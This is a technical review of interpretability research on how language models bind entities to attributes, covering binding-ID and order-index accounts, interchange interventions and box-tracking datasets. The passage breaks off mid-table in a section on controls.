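# Entity binding and tracking tasks in language models: whether mechanisms found with small templates hold beyond them

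## What a binding task is and how a mechanism is inferred from it

Entity binding is the problem of representing which fact belongs to which thing in a text. It comes up whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind, so a language model (a neural network trained to predict how a text continues) meets it constantly. A minimal case looks like this:

> The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M. Box Z contains the

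A model that binds correctly gives "coffee" a higher probability than "stone" as the next word. It can't rely on general knowledge, because the pairing of Box Z with coffee holds only in this text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that binding must therefore happen in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, rather than in its weights, which are fixed during training. Entity tracking is the harder version, in which the text also reports changes. If the coffee is then moved from Box Z to Box M, the correct answer changes.

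Since 2023, several groups have used texts of this sort to study how models find the answer internally, and have made rather definite claims about tags, list positions and pointers. Those claims are hard to judge without knowing how the texts are made and what the experiments can show.

### The parts of the task

The text above is shortened from an example in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). The boxes are its entities, the things a question asks about. The coffee and the stone are their attributes, what the text gives for each box. Some papers call both "entities". A role is a slot in the relation, and this relation has two, the object and the box. The words that fill the roles in one clause form an entity group, so the groups here are (coffee, Z) and (stone, M). The number of groups is n and the number of roles is m, both 2 in this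 example.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, write the groups as a binding matrix, with a row for each group and a column for each role:

| | Object | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | coffee | Z |
| Group 2 | stone | M |

The template is the rest of the text, which consists of the frame "The … is in Box …", repeated for each row, and the unfinished sentence at the end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat it as a function that takes a matrix, the word to ask about and the word wanted in reply, and returns the filled-in text. If the question is about M instead of Z, the right answer becomes "stone". Exchanging the two rows changes only the order of the facts. The same approach works with three roles, as in one of their tasks where the columns are a musician, a style of music and an instrument, so m = 3.

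A group's order index is easy to confuse with its token position. The order index is the group's place in the list (first, second, third). Token position counts tokens, the units into which a model cuts its text, from the start of the text. If every word and every comma is one token, Z is at position 6 and M at position 13, and each further box would come seven tokens later. In a plain template, then, each number can be worked out from the other. A researcher who finds an internal signal for "second" has to add filler words to learn which of the two it encodes. Dai and colleagues do this by opening some texts with phrases such as "I will find out that". They also note that where each entity has exactly one attribute, an abstract label for the pair and the pair's place in the list are interchangeable. The plain box text cannot separate those either.

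### What happens inside the model

The models are transformers, which keep one vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, for each token of the text. Each layer updates this vector, called the residual stream, by adding to it. Most of this computation handles each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. At each position, attention weights the other positions by relevance and adds a mixture of the information stored there.

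In the models examined in the mechanism studies, attention runs only backwards, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In "The coffee is in Box Z", the vector at "Z" can contain information about coffee, but the vector at "coffee" cannot contain anything about Z, because Z has not yet appeared. The model's prediction comes from the vector at the last token of the text, "the", which can draw on everything before it. A theory of binding therefore has to explain how information about the right object gets from its place in the list to that final vector, and which positions it passes through.

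### Swapping one state for another

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on two texts, takes part of its internal state from one run, puts it into the other run, and looks at the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a pair of box texts for this, in which the question names an object and the answer is a box:

| Place in list | Original text | Counterfactual text |
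|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottle in C | bottle in Q |
| 2 | pen in A | ball in A |
| 3 | ball in Q | pen in C |
| 4 | rock in N | rock in N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |
| Right answer | N | C |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual text and save the residual stream at the last token, at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the original text up to the same layer.
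3. Overwrite the last token's vector with the saved one, leaving every other token alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

After the swap, the model still has the original list to search, but its last token carries whatever the counterfactual run had computed so far about what to search for. The two texts differ so that each hypothesis about what this information is predicts a different answer.

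If the model still answers N, the saved vector carried nothing at that layer that affects the choice of box. If it answers Q, the vector carried a position in the list, since the pen was third in the counterfactual text and Q is the third box in the original (the positional mechanism). If it answers A, the vector carried the identity of the word in the question, since the pen is in A in the original text (the lexical mechanism). If it answers C, the vector pointed to the answer word itself, wherever that word now appears in the list (the reflexive mechanism).

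An output of C could also mean that the saved vector already contained the finished answer, since C is the right answer to the counterfactual question. This is more likely at later layers, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the swap at the last layer before the answer arrives at the final token. They also ran pairs in which the counterfactual answer does not occur in the original text. In those pairs, a pointer would have nothing to point to, but the model would still output a finished answer stored in the vector.

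An experiment like this depends mostly on the design of the pair. A text with two boxes has only two possible answers, so no single swap on it could distinguish all four explanations. With a longer list, the model may name a box that none of the explanations predicted, which would show that they are incomplete.

Feng and Steinhardt swap vectors earlier in the text, at the names and countries inside the list instead of at the last token. Later words normally draw on the swapped word through attention, so the swap would change their vectors too. To find out what a single word's vector stores, Feng and Steinhardt keep the vectors of the later words in the list at their original values. If the answer then stayed the same, that would mean the vector plays no part in the task. If the answer followed the second text in every respect, that would mean the vector holds the entire list, which they consider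 implausible. The informative results are between these two, for instance when the model pairs the new country with the person who had the old one and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

### Why a probe proves less

An easier way to study a model's internals is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes internal vectors as input and predicts some property, such as which object is in the box. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it. A vector of several thousand numbers holds a lot of information, and the probe is trained to extract the relevant part whether or not any later layer uses it.

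A signal that a probe can read may not affect the model's answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), probes read a signal for "this object has been removed" more accurately from the box's token than from the object's, yet erasing the signal at the box's token had no effect on whether the model named the removed object. Dai and colleagues found a direction in the model's vectors along which the order of the groups increases. They called this correlational evidence, then edited the vectors along that direction to see whether the answers changed.

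A large enough edit to a network's internal state in any direction will change its answers, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the direction matters. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the vectors of second-listed and first-listed attributes from 500 samples, then added it to one attribute's vector and subtracted it from the other's, which they call a mean intervention. If that difference carries the binding, the two answers should swap. The edit reduced accuracy to 3% or below. As a control, they repeated it with vectors of the same length pointing in random directions, and accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

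They also used random vectors as a control in the reverse test. They erased the binding information, then tested whether difference vectors from a different task would restore it. Random vectors should not restore it, and they didn't. Accuracy with them was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

A random-direction control is useful but weak. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to anything the model uses, so nearly any meaningful direction will have a larger effect. The same experiments included a stronger check, which shifted the entities and the attributes at once. The binding account predicts that the two shifts cancel and the original answers return, even though shifting both disturbs the model more than either shift alone.

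### How the results are scored

Feng and Steinhardt sample 100 texts for each test and ask about every entity in each text. Their top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct attribute gets the highest log probability among the attributes in the text. With n groups, guessing gives 1/n. Because only the attributes in the text are compared, a model can be marked correct even if it would have continued with a word that isn't one of them.

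Their preferred measure is median-calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a bias. Attributes in later positions tend to get higher probabilities whichever entity the question names. The correction takes, for each place in the list, the median log probability across all texts and questions, subtracts it, and only then picks the highest. Invented numbers for the coffee and the stone show the effect:

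| Question | Coffee, raw | Stone, raw | Coffee, calibrated | Stone, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Z | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.65 | −0.3 |
| Box M | −2.5 | −0.4 | −0.65 | +0.3 |

Before calibration, "stone" scores higher for both questions, so top-1 accuracy is 50%. The median scores are −1.85 for "coffee" and −0.7 for "stone". Subtracting them gives the right answer to each question and raises accuracy to 100%. Feng and Steinhardt argue that this is fair because the calibration never uses the correct pairings, so it cannot leak them. That seems right, but the calibrated accuracy measures what information the model has about the pairs, and it can be much higher than the share of right answers a user would see.

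Two further measures describe the effect of an intervention. The first uses logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before it turns scores into probabilities. Dai and colleagues define the logit difference as the change in one token's logit between the original run and the edited run. Tang and colleagues make the same kind of subtraction between a text with and without a removal sentence. The second measure, which Dai and colleagues call logit flip, is the share of texts in which the model's answer after the edit is a given attribute. An edit can change the first measure without changing the second, for example by raising the logit of "stone" in every text but never enough to change an answer.

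All of these help in judging faithfulness, which is how much of the model's actual behaviour a proposed mechanism reproduces. A mechanism can be real and still have low faithfulness if it is one of several that produce the behaviour.

### The box dataset

Many of the box texts come from a dataset that Kim and Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). They designed it to test behaviour rather than internal mechanisms, and they built it because they distrusted an earlier result. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas had trained a probe that recovered the state of about three quarters of the entities in a text. One of their sources, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to pour, drain and mix them.

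Kim and Schuster re-examined the successes and found that 62.7% of the states in the test were the same as the initial ones, because an instruction affects at most two beakers. Another 24.9% were beakers that had held liquid and ended up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. Only the remaining 12.4% required tracking. The probe got 3.1% of those right, compared with 86.8% of the rest.

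Their replacement has 2,200 scenarios. Each has seven boxes, which hold at most three objects each and start with an average of two. The objects come from a list of 100 nouns like "book", "rock" and "brain". Twelve random operations follow, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them, or moves them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence of the form "Box 1 contains" for every box, after the initial description and after each operation. That makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario, or about 200,000 in all.

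Four shortcuts were on their list to block:

- **World knowledge.** Eggs often end up in bowls, and a model may have learned as much. Nothing in ordinary text predicts which numbered box a rock is in.
- **Giveaway words.** No operation empties a box outright, so no single instruction makes the earlier history irrelevant.
- **Familiar wording.** In some versions the examples a model learns from and the ones it faces in the test share almost no words. "Put the car into Box 1" becomes "Place the furby inside Container A".
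- **Slot-filling.** Each initial state has a signature, the number of objects in each box (2111111, say). No signature appears in both the training and the test texts, so a model cannot memorise a pattern and drop new nouns into it.

The binding studies then removed the operations. The box texts of Dai and colleagues consist of an initial description of seven boxes and a question. The task's designers consider this part too easy to count as tracking. Their later paper, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), reports it separately, because a model can answer by copying from the description when no operation has touched the box in question. The model must still copy the right object out of seven, and how it picks that object is the binding question. But a mechanism that is good enough for copying may not work once the contents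 change.

The wording also changed, from "Box 1 contains the apple" in Kim and Schuster to "The apple is in Box 1" in Tang and colleagues. Dai and colleagues also put the object first, as does *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024). That paper proposes a modified form of attention and takes its box texts from Kim and Schuster, with small changes by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues. With the old wording, the question "Box 1 contains the" repeats part of the description word for word, so a model can answer by continuing the string as before. The new wording prevents this. It also puts every object before its box, which helps determine which token can hold information about the pair, since a token can't attend to later ones. Some of what a study finds about where binding happens will therefore depend on the sentence its designers chose.

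### How small the materials are

| Study | Groups or boxes per text | Words to fill the slots | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Schuster | 7 boxes | 100 objects | 12 operations per scenario |
| Feng and Steinhardt | 2 or 3 groups | single-token names and countries in the main task | no operations |
| Dai and colleagues | 7 groups | 224 single-token objects, 523 single-token names | 1,000 texts per dataset; no operations |
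| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 3 to 20 groups | sets of 23 to 80 words | ten tasks, nine of them with three roles; no operations |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 boxes | 100 single-token objects | up to 12 operations |

Seven different objects and seven different names from the lists of Dai and colleagues can fill their template in more than 10³⁵ ways, but the texts within one dataset vary little. They share a frame, and their clauses have the same length and differ only in short, familiar words.

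Researchers use fixed templates and single-token words because they make swaps and scoring easier. A swap needs matching positions in the two texts. If "coffee" is one token and its counterpart is three, every later word shifts and it is no longer obvious which vector should replace which. Feng and Steinhardt included one task whose attributes are whole sentences, and they said in advance that they did not expect their edits to the attributes to work there. The template also fixes the right answer, and when that answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability directly.

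The counterfactual should differ from the original in only one respect. In a generated text, this requires changing one cell of the matrix, but in a newspaper article, changing who lives where may contradict several later sentences. Even in the box world, Tang and colleagues found that counterfactuals for removal often describe something impossible, because an object can't be taken out of a box that does not contain it.

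The small templates make the experiments possible, but they may also make the findings narrow. A mechanism found with them could fail to carry over to other texts in several ways. The model might not use it there at all. The model might still use it but rely on it less, with another mechanism making up the difference. Or the mechanism might be intact but go undetected because the swap depends on aligned single tokens, which would be a limitation of the method. For each proposed mechanism, the question is which of these happens when the lists get longer, the wording varies, the words are unfamiliar or the boxes change their contents.

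## The view that models attach an abstract tag to each pair

Much of the debate about binding mechanisms goes back to Feng and Steinhardt, who argued in 2023 that a model gives each pair in a text an abstract tag, called a binding ID, and stores it with both members of the pair. On this view, the model answers a question about a person by looking up the person's tag and retrieving the attribute that has the same one. The tag links the person to the attribute but doesn't describe either.

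Most of their experiments use a task called capitals, with texts like this:

> Ann lives in the capital city of Peru. Omar lives in the capital city of Japan.

The prompt then asks which city one of the two lives in. The right answer for Ann is "Lima", which does not appear in the text, so the model has to get Ann's country from the text and recall the capital from its training. The main results are for two pairs and LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters.

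### What the hypothesis predicts

Feng and Steinhardt state the hypothesis with two binding functions. Γ_E(e, k) is the internal state (the residual stream in every layer) at the token of an entity e with tag k. Γ_A(a, k) is the same for an attribute a. For the text above, the model would store Γ_E(Ann, 1), Γ_A(Peru, 1), Γ_E(Omar, 2) and Γ_A(Japan, 2). Under the hypothesis, the word and the tag are also the only information in these states that affects the answer.

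Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "Peru" with the state at "Egypt" from a second text, in which Egypt is the first country. Γ_A(Peru, 1) then becomes Γ_A(Egypt, 1). The tag is still 1, so the model should place Ann in Cairo and leave Omar in Tokyo. This prediction is called factorizability because it treats each state as a word and a tag that vary independently.

The other prediction is position independence. If the model finds Peru by its tag, it shouldn't matter whether Peru's state comes before or after Japan's. If the two states swap positions and keep their tags, the model should still answer that Ann lives in Lima.

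### Swapping words between texts

To test factorizability, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the name's state, the country's state, both or neither in one pair at a time, using states from a second text. Each time, they asked about all the names in both texts and measured the average log probability of each possible answer. The results matched the prediction. When they replaced only the country's state in the first pair, the answer about the first person became the new country's capital, and the answer about the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both states, asking about the new name gave the new capital, while asking about the old name gave all the answers roughly equal probabilities.

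The token right after each name also contained binding information, so every swap of a name had to cover two tokens. This complicates the idea that the tag is stored at the word itself.

The result counts against a simpler account, which *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes alongside the tag account. When a model reads that a square is red, it could store "square" and "red" together at the token "red". In the capitals task, Peru's state would then contain the name Ann, and the model would answer by searching for the country stored with Ann. But a state from a second text would contain someone else's name, so the search for Ann would find nothing.

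The model could still reach the new country by elimination, because Japan is stored with Omar. Replacing both countries at once would rule this out, but the published test changes only one pair at a time. The tag-switching experiment described below rules it out in a different way.

### Moving a state to another position

Testing position independence requires moving a state without altering it. The models in the study allow this because of how they handle position. Some transformers add position information to each token's vector at the start. LLaMA models, and the Pythia models that the study also covers, use rotary position embeddings instead, which apply position only when attention compares two tokens. When the token at position m draws on the token at position n, the attention score comes from

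(R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n)

where x_m and x_n are the two tokens' vectors, W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and R_m and R_n are rotations that depend on position. To move a state from position n to position n*, Feng and Steinhardt replace R_n with the rotation for n*. The vector x_n stays as it was, but later tokens now treat it as if it were somewhere else.

They moved the two names past each other one token at a time. In a made-up example, Ann starts at position 20 and Omar at 30. The first step puts them at 21 and 29, and the last at 30 and 20. They then did the same with the countries. If the model paired names with countries by token position alone, its answers would have swapped by the last step.

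Almost nothing changed for the names, but for the countries there was a small, gradual drift in favour of whichever one moved later in the text. Feng and Steinhardt regard this drift as the bias that calibrated accuracy corrects. They suggest that it arises because rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favour countries nearer the question. The drift affects both questions alike, so it can't be how the model determines which country is Ann's.

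However, the test excludes less than its name suggests. It changes a state's apparent position when later tokens use it, but the model computed that state while the word was in its original place. If the state already contained something like "first country in the list", that information would move with it. The result is therefore strong evidence against retrieval by token position, but little evidence for or against retrieval by order index.

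### Adding and subtracting tags

So far the hypothesis says only that each state combines a word and a tag. Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the combination is simple addition:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is a content vector, which represents the word, and b is a tag vector. The two members of a pair can have different tag vectors. Tag 1 consists of b_E(1) for the name and b_A(1) for the country, which the model treats as matching.

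A researcher can observe only the sums, not b itself, but can estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimate this difference for the countries, Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1), with the average over 500 samples described earlier. Each country is equally likely to come first or second, so the content vectors should cancel and leave the difference between the tags.

With this vector, a mean intervention can switch the tags. Adding Δ_A to Peru's state gives

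f_A(Peru) + b_A(1) + b_A(2) − b_A(1) = f_A(Peru) + b_A(2)

and subtracting it from Japan's state gives f_A(Japan) + b_A(1). Peru now has Omar's tag and Japan has Ann's. Switching the names' tags as well should undo the effect:

| | Original | Countries' tags switched | Both sides switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | tag 1 | tag 1 | tag 2 |
| Peru | tag 1 | tag 2 | tag 2 |
| Omar | tag 2 | tag 2 | tag 1 |
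| Japan | tag 2 | tag 1 | tag 1 |
| Predicted answer for Ann | Lima | Tokyo | Lima |
| Predicted answer for Omar | Tokyo | Lima | Tokyo |

The measured accuracies, scored against the original pairs, were:

| | No change | Attributes switched | Entities switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Question about second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
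| First person, random vectors | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person, random vectors | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 0.00 to 0.03 means that the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If its bindings had only been damaged, it would still have been right about half the time, because there were two possible answers.

This also addresses the loophole in the word-swapping test. The edit uses an average over hundreds of random texts, which contains no particular name, so it can't work by storing Omar's name with Peru. It must change something abstract in the sense the hypothesis requires.

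But the averaging keeps every systematic difference between second-listed and first-listed countries. That includes the difference between arbitrary tags, if the model has them, and the difference in list order, if the model records it. The vector that switches the tags is by construction a vector from "first" to "second".

### Near and distant tags

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether a model can use tags other than those it produces itself. For computational reasons, they ran this experiment on the smaller LLaMA-13b. In a text with two pairs, they subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same tag and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new tags to the two pairs and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again.

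In texts with three pairs, they measured the difference vectors from tag 1 to tag 2 and from tag 1 to tag 3, then combined the two to make the new tags. The possible combinations form a plane that contains the model's own three tags. They then held one pair's tag fixed and moved the other pair's tag across the plane.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two tags were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for points outside the triangle formed by the model's own three tags. Random vectors did not work as tags, so the plane matters, but almost any two well-separated points within it will do. The tags therefore behave more like locations than like a fixed set of symbols. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, compare tags by the distance between them.

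A list of twenty pairs would need twenty tags, each far enough from the others for the model to distinguish them. The experiment never puts more than two tags in a text, so it doesn't show how many the model could tell apart.

It also leaves open how a name's tag vector relates to the matching country's, because it uses only differences. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, addressed this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their procedure has three steps:

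1. Erase the binding by moving both pairs' tags to their midpoint. This means adding half the difference vector to the first pair and subtracting half from the second.
2. Measure how a small change x to the names' states and a small change y to the countries' states jointly affect the probability of the right answer. The mixed second derivative of that probability gives a matrix H, which records which directions on the two sides match.
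3. Keep only the strongest directions in H as the candidate binding subspace.

Swapping two names' components within this subspace, while leaving the rest of their states unchanged, switched the pairs. Feng and colleagues computed the subspace from texts with two pairs, but it also worked in texts with three. This is some evidence that the method finds a structure in the model rather than something specific to two-pair texts, though three pairs is still a small number.

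### Other models and harder questions

The best argument for the hypothesis is that the same edits work with more pairs and across many models. Feng and Steinhardt repeated the tag switch with three pairs, using a cyclic shift in which the first name gets the second tag, the second gets the third, and the third gets the first. This is a harder test than swapping two tags, because guessing is right only 33% of the time and each answer has to change to a particular one of the other two. The edits worked in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked more reliably in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt took this as a sign that larger models can have cleaner internal structure than smaller ones.

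In LLaMA-30b, the edits also worked on most of the other tasks, including one about people and foods and one about coloured shapes. One variant lists all the names before all the countries, so a name and its country no longer share a clause. Tag differences taken from one task often worked in another.

A harder test asks the model to reason with the edited pairs. The text says who lives in which country's capital, and the question adds facts such as which colour the person living in Paris likes. To name Elizabeth's favourite colour, the model must go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris, and from Paris to the colour. On this task, LLaMA-65b had the following accuracies:

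| | No change | Attributes switched | Entities switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Second person | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

The switched accuracies are about what a complete switch should produce, even though they are well above zero. A model that chooses between two answers and gets about three quarters right should give the original answer about a quarter of the time after a perfect switch. So the edit seems to change the pairing that the later reasoning steps use, not just the final word.

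The mechanism's generality is limited. Both model families use rotary embeddings, and the smaller models did not show the mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt also report a multiple-choice task in which a model binds each label directly to its option, without a tag. Their abstract is more restrained in the published conference version than in the preprint. They no longer mention every sufficiently large model, and claim that the vectors "often transfer across tasks".

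### Whether the two properties imply a tag

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any model with factorizability and position independence must use the binding ID mechanism.

1. Take any text in which Ann is the first person, save the state at her name, and call it Γ_E(Ann, 1). By factorizability, this state can stand in for the first name in any other text, with the predicted effect. It therefore depends, as far as the answers are concerned, only on the name and the number. Doing this for every word and every number gives the two binding functions.
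2. By position independence, the states can change places without affecting the answers. What remains to determine the pairing is which states have the same number.

The reasoning holds if both properties hold exactly, but the tests show that they hold on average, over 100 texts sampled from one template at a time. The gap seems minor, given how clean the results are.

A more serious problem is that the argument shows only that some abstract label connects the members of a pair, not that the label is arbitrary, as a cloakroom number would be. The appendix defines the mechanism as states that depend on a word and a number, together with a model that pairs equal numbers. The definition does not restrict what the number means inside the model, and step 1 obtains the state for number k from a text in which the word belongs to the k-th pair, so the number starts out as a place in the list. A model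 that stored "first" and "second" with its words, and matched first with first, would therefore satisfy the definition.

The evidence also reveals little about how the model finds the matching tag. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two pairs and a question, then switched the tags much as Feng and Steinhardt had. With a large vocabulary and freely varied data, the switch changed the answer to the other attribute in 100% of cases. With a vocabulary of five words, which allows at most 800 different sequences, the rate was 23%. The rate was 44% when every word had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. The test can therefore produce low scores, which makes a high score informative.

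But Li and Webb also got 100% from a multilayer perceptron, a plain network that takes in the whole sequence at once and has no attention heads to compare one token's tag with another's. They leave open how it does the task. A successful switch shows that an abstract state in the network determines the pairing, whatever procedure the network then uses to turn that state into an answer.

### What two or three pairs cannot show

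Like the plain box texts, these texts cannot be used to distinguish a tag from a place in the list. Even in the variant that lists the names separately, the first name still belongs to the first country. Bogdan and Lindsey later summarised the earlier findings as a model encoding the concept of "first entity" on both words, which could also describe either a tag or an order index.

A list of two pairs also has no middle, and a list of three has only one middle pair. A mechanism that works well at both ends of a list and poorly in between would therefore look almost perfect on lists this short. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found this pattern for retrieval by position, which becomes unreliable in the middle as the list grows.

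Dai and colleagues argued in 2024 that the binding ID account had missed the order index, and that this index is what causally affects the binding.

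## The view that models look up a place in the list

On this view, the label that joins Ann to Peru means "first". To answer a question about Ann, the model works out that she is the first person in the list and then fetches the first country. The binding ID experiments are consistent with this view, because every label in their texts corresponds to a place in the list. Researchers who favour the view have tried to find how the model represents that place and to show that changing the representation changes the answer.

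### The attention heads that carry the place

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced which attention heads LLaMA-7B uses on texts with seven boxes and no operations. They were looking for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task without the rest.

They worked backwards from the answer with a method called path patching. For each box text they made a noise text with different objects, letters and question. They then replaced the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from the noise text, and measured

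(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the right answer. A score of −0.5 means that the replacement halved the probability. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. This gave 90 heads. Removing the ones that contributed less than 1% left 72, in four groups.

For a text that begins "The apple is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the", the groups work in this order:

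| Group | Heads | Token where they work | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | "F" in the list | the words of the same clause | something about the clause |
| Position Detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | the place of the right object |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | the last token | "F" in the question | the same place |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | the last token | "apple" | the word "apple" |

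The Position Transmitters affect the Value Fetchers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. The Value Fetchers then copy the object from its own token, not from the Position Transmitters.

To find out what each group passes on, Prakash and colleagues swapped head outputs between texts that had no objects or letters in common. For example, the original text puts a document in X, a pot in Y and a cross in Z, followed by a question about X. The question in the other text is about the third of its own boxes. If a head's output carries the place, moving it from the other text to the original should make the model answer "cross", which is wrong for the original question and absent from the other text. By this test, 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carry the place. All 40 Value Fetchers carry the object. The Structure Readers' outputs did not fit the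 place, the object or the letter of the box, so they are named only for what they attend to.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces

To test the circuit on its own, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average. They did the same in three models that other training had produced from LLaMA-7B, using the heads they had found in the original:

| Model | Further training | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
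|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with a method that trains few parameters | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | the same arithmetic, all parameters | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing among the seven objects gives 0.14, and random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less.

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. A score of 1.00 means both get the same number of questions right, though not necessarily the same ones. The score can also exceed 1. When the researchers ran a circuit found in Goat-7B inside LLaMA-7B, its accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Some of the heads they had switched off must have been making the answers worse.

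The model also evidently uses heads outside the circuit for some of the same work, at least when the main heads are missing. Without the Value Fetchers, the circuit's accuracy falls to 0, while the full model still gets 0.19. Without the Position Transmitters, the circuit gets 0.02 and the full model 0.23. The Structure Readers matter least, since the full model still gets 0.58 without them.

After training on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are better than LLaMA-7B at a task about boxes. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the circuit's Value Fetchers from each fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B as it read the same text. This alone raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped, but less. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to carry out the same steps as LLaMA-7B, but better, and produce outputs that it can still use.

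Searching from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B gave a circuit of 175 heads in each model. The paper describes these larger circuits as roughly containing the original one, but when heads are compared group by group, each includes only 54 of the original 72. Since all four models descend from LLaMA-7B, their agreement shows that the mechanism survives further training, but not that separately trained models develop it.

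"Place" could still mean several things. In further swaps, the researchers altered the second text and checked whether the Position Transmitters still pointed to the expected object. Accuracy was 0.35 with random text at the start, 0.38 with extra words between the object and its box, and 0.25 with an extra clause at the start. In the extra-clause test, the researchers scored the answer as if that clause didn't count, so a model that counts clauses from the beginning should do worse, as this one did. Naming three additional boxes before the right clause reduced accuracy to 0.20. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model counts the pairs from the start of the text, but none of these accuracies is high, and the researchers say the nature of the positional information needs more work.

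### A direction that encodes order

Dai and colleagues looked for the order index in the model's vectors instead of its heads. They ran Llama2-7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B, on 1,000 texts with seven pairs each and saved the vector at the box's letter in the question. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these vectors varied most.

In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the vectors lined up along the first direction in the order the boxes were listed. The vectors for letters of first-listed boxes were at one end and those for seventh-listed boxes at the other, whatever the letters were. The analysis did not use the order index, so order must be one of the largest differences among these vectors. A second method, which used the order index to find the best direction, gave almost the same result.

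To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the vector of the first-listed box with the formula

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original vector, B projects it onto the two directions, and Bᵀ turns the result back into a full vector. The step size v is 2.5, β is the number of steps, and α, which scales the edit, is 3. If s is the original coordinate along the order direction, the edited one is

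s + 3(s + 2.5β) = 4s + 7.5β

Each step therefore adds 7.5. As printed, the formula also quadruples the box's original coordinate even when β is zero, so the steps don't start exactly from that coordinate.

In one example the boxes contain, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The question is about Box Z, which contains the coffee:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
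| Expected from the order | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model repeats "map" and skips "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay inside the current range or jump over the next one.

They print 18 such examples across six kinds of text, including text about people who sell or push things. Of the 108 answers, 88 are as expected. The other 20 all occur at three, four or five steps, and each is an attribute next to the expected one. The printed examples may be tidier than the rest, but averages over the full datasets show the same pattern, with each attribute's logit peaking at about the number of steps that leads to its place. The edit also worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which did not start from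 the same trained model, and in FLoat-7B.

They also tried an edit much closer to the mean intervention of Feng and Steinhardt. They took the average difference between first-listed boxes and, say, fourth-listed boxes, but kept only the part in the two directions. Adding it changed the answers in the same way, so a difference vector needs only two directions out of thousands to have this effect. The result can't show that these directions hold order rather than tags, because order and tags coincide in the texts used to find them.

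### Order index is not token position

In these texts, later boxes are also further from the start, so the direction might encode token position rather than the box's place in the list. Dai and colleagues used three controls to separate the two.

**Repeated clauses.** They repeated a fixed clause to move a box without changing its order index, as in this simplified pair:

| Clause | Text 1 | Text 2 |
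|---|---|---|
| 1 | PC in Z | PC in Z |
| 2 | PC in Z | pen in E |
| 3 | hat in F | hat in F |

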